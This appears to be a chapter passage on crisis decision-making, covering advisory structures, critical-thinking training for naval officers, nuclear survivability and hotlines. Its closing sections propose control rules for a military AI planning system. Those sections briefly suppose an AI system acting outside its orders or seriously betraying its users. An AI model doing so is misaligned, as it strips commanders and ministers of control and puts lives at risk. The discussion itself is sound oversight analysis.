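George thought past reorganisations of American foreign policymaking had brought only marginal and uneven improvements. He doubted that any one structure would suit every president, since Franklin Roosevelt was freewheeling and Richard Nixon was orderly and withdrawn. He put more weight on managing the process from day to day.

Someone has to check that officials have looked for missing information, identified all the interests at stake, and worked out what each option might lead to. This person, whom George called the custodian, can step in when any of this essential work has not been done, without having to know whether stress, rivalry or laziness is to blame.

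George also thought the wider bureaucracy could correct leaders' mistakes. A few frightened people at the top may forget about an ally or a trade route, but the department responsible for it will object. In a related approach, multiple advocacy, the president hears advisers argue freely for different options before choosing. In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens studied how this worked under President Carter, with the national security adviser as custodian. The roles of adviser and custodian can conflict, since an adviser who favours one option has a reason to give its opponents less time.

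A leader under strain may want comfort more than criticism from advisers who are also friends. President Coolidge kept a friend, Frank Stearns, close by for company but never consulted him on policy. George warned that leaders can take such caution too far and cut themselves off from good advice.

### Assigned critics and lists of options

A devil's advocate is an adviser whose job is to argue against the group's preferred choice. In theory, this makes dissent safe, since the critic is only doing what the leader asked. George was not optimistic about the practice, citing accounts by two former members of the Johnson administration. A group that expects one member to object can listen politely, feel that it has heard the other side and keep its original choice.

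In another method, everyone criticises the conclusion. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998, *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*) taught naval officers to imagine that an infallible crystal ball has declared their assessment wrong. The officers must explain how it could be wrong despite the evidence. The crystal ball then rejects their explanation, and they have to find another.

One of the real incidents behind the course shows similar reasoning. An aircraft approached an American cruiser from the direction of Iran, flying low and ignoring electronic requests to identify itself. Only its slow speed did not fit an attack, so the air defence officer tried to explain it. If the pilot was searching for the ship by eye, he would not be flying straight. If he already knew where it was, he would be heading directly for it. If he was using radar, the ship would have detected the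 signal. The only hostile explanation left was that the pilot meant to fire blind, which seemed unlikely, so the officer held fire and warned the aircraft by pointing the ship's fire-control radar at it. The aircraft immediately identified itself as friendly.

Cohen and colleagues say the exercise takes only a few minutes, and that trainees begin to look for exceptions unprompted after about half an hour of practice. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* reports an Army experiment in which similar training neither lowered officers' confidence in their assessments nor made them oversensitive to information. This is some evidence against the concern that the exercise makes officers hesitant.

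A simpler rule is that the leader may not decide until advisers have put, say, three options in writing, including waiting or acting on a smaller scale. This would have made the minister consider withdrawing the ships. Officials can defeat the rule by adding two absurd options to the one they want.

The right length for the list of options depends on how much harm delay does. In the earlier calculation for a novel situation, the best of one, two, three and four random options scored 50, 67, 75 and 80 points on average. If the delay from examining each extra option reduces the result by 6 points, the second and third are worth examining but the fourth is not. If it reduces the result by 10, the list should stop at two. An expert facing a familiar problem may need only one option.

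There is little direct evidence on how well assigned critics or required lists work under a real deadline. Cohen and colleagues tested their training on serving officers at two naval training facilities, a setting closer to real conditions than a student experiment but still not a crisis. Assigned critics and required lists both take time, so a group under pressure is likely to drop them first.

### Forces that can wait

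Governments can also reduce the need to decide quickly. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear missiles on land and an attack would destroy 90 per cent of them. A president who waits to see whether the warning is real may be left with 20. If 100 of the missiles were instead on submarines that the enemy could not find, the president would still have 110 after waiting, and so would be under less pressure to act on a doubtful warning.

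Leaders and communications also have to survive an attack. George noted that more accurate missiles, based closer to their targets, had raised fears of a "decapitation" strike on political and military command posts. Hidden submarines give leaders little extra time to decide if an attack would leave nobody to give the submarines orders. A president might also want to attack early to destroy the enemy's remaining missiles, even if the country's own were safe.

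### Talking to the other side

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. In the Middle East war of 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the *Liberty*, a US Navy ship under attack, and not to join the fighting. Without that explanation, Soviet commanders might have prepared for the United States to enter the war.

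A hotline between governments cannot help if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Leaders may also distrust what they hear on a hotline, since an attacker has a strong reason to claim that an attack was an accident.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' written statements, which match closely except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". The quoted passages do not define an incident or specify who would answer a call. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, but the Chinese statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US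 agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment does not cover conventional strikes, and the leaders did not define control, which could mean examining the evidence or only approving a machine's recommendation. Like the American policy of keeping a human in the loop, the commitment does not guarantee the person deciding enough time.

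### Deliberate pauses

Experienced naval officers find more time to deliberate than less experienced ones do. Cohen and colleagues report that less experienced officers tend to stop thinking and prepare to shoot once their ship is within the official range of an enemy's weapons. Experienced officers consider how close that enemy has come before firing in the past, and what it would have to do first, such as change altitude. They also plan their response in advance so that they can wait longer and still react in time.

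Cohen and colleagues suggest pausing to think when the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the situation is unfamiliar or uncertain. All three conditions will often hold for a president considering the first strike on another country's territory, but a ship's crew with a missile 40 seconds away cannot safely delay.

Automated forces would need built-in pauses, because a telephone call is too slow for them. In the earlier example, attacks that grew by 20 per cent each time reached 38 times their original size in ten minutes. If both systems had to stop after three responses until a commander renewed their permission, the latest attack would be 1.7 times the size of the first (1.2³). The leaders could then use their incident channel while the fighting was still small. But if only one side stopped, the other could keep firing, so few navies would accept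 such a limit on their defences against incoming missiles. A limit on attacks against new targets would be easier to accept.

### Setting rules for AI before a crisis

Good evidence about an AI system usually takes longer to gather than a crisis allows, so it is best gathered beforehand. A navy could adopt three kinds of rule for its planning system.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Test | The system may direct missiles only after passing tests of that job |
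| Limit on authority | Until then, it has no connection to weapons |
| Condition for withdrawal | Crews disconnect it after any unexplained action outside its orders |

Under these rules, the navy would have had a year to run the ten-day test before the admiral's request, with little delay. The officials who wrote the rules could also consult engineers and critics whom nobody would have time to call on the third day of a war. Exercises could give officers practice at spotting bad advice, with the kind of prompt feedback that may have helped people who were solving puzzles with a chatbot.

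Rules for when to stop using a system are the easiest to neglect, because a crew that depends on the system will find reasons to keep it running, especially in battle. The crew can realistically follow these rules only if it regularly practises working without the system.

Rules written in peacetime can still be wrong. The navy may replace the model, or the emergency may require a job that nobody thought to test. A government would have to repeat the tests after major changes and allow exceptions.

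### When leaders waive the rules

The main objection is that leaders can waive such rules when the rules matter most. A frightened minister who would have trusted the system without a rule may sign the waiver. Some leaders act without approval, as Churchill did in 1914 when he called out the naval reserves after the Cabinet had refused permission.

A waiver at least makes the minister notice the decision and sign for it. Requiring a second signature from someone outside the crisis team is a stronger safeguard. Suppose ministers want waivers in ten crises, and are right in four and wrong in six. The second official blocks four of the mistaken waivers, but also one of the justified ones. The requirement then does more good than harm unless blocking a justified waiver is more than four times as harmful as allowing a mistaken one, which it could be if, for example, a fleet is about to sink. The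 calculation also assumes that the second official judges independently, which is doubtful if the minister can dismiss them.

Waivers can also expire. If a system had a 0.1 per cent chance each day of seriously betraying its users, a three-day waiver would carry a risk of about 0.3 per cent. If the waiver stayed in force for a year because nobody remembered to cancel it, the risk would be about 31 per cent.

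A legislature can put the most important limits into law. A statute would bind the Pentagon's waiver board, unlike an internal directive. Engineers can make some limits even harder to waive by not connecting the software to the weapons. The minister then could not give the software control of the missiles within the hour, even if that were the only way to save the fleet.
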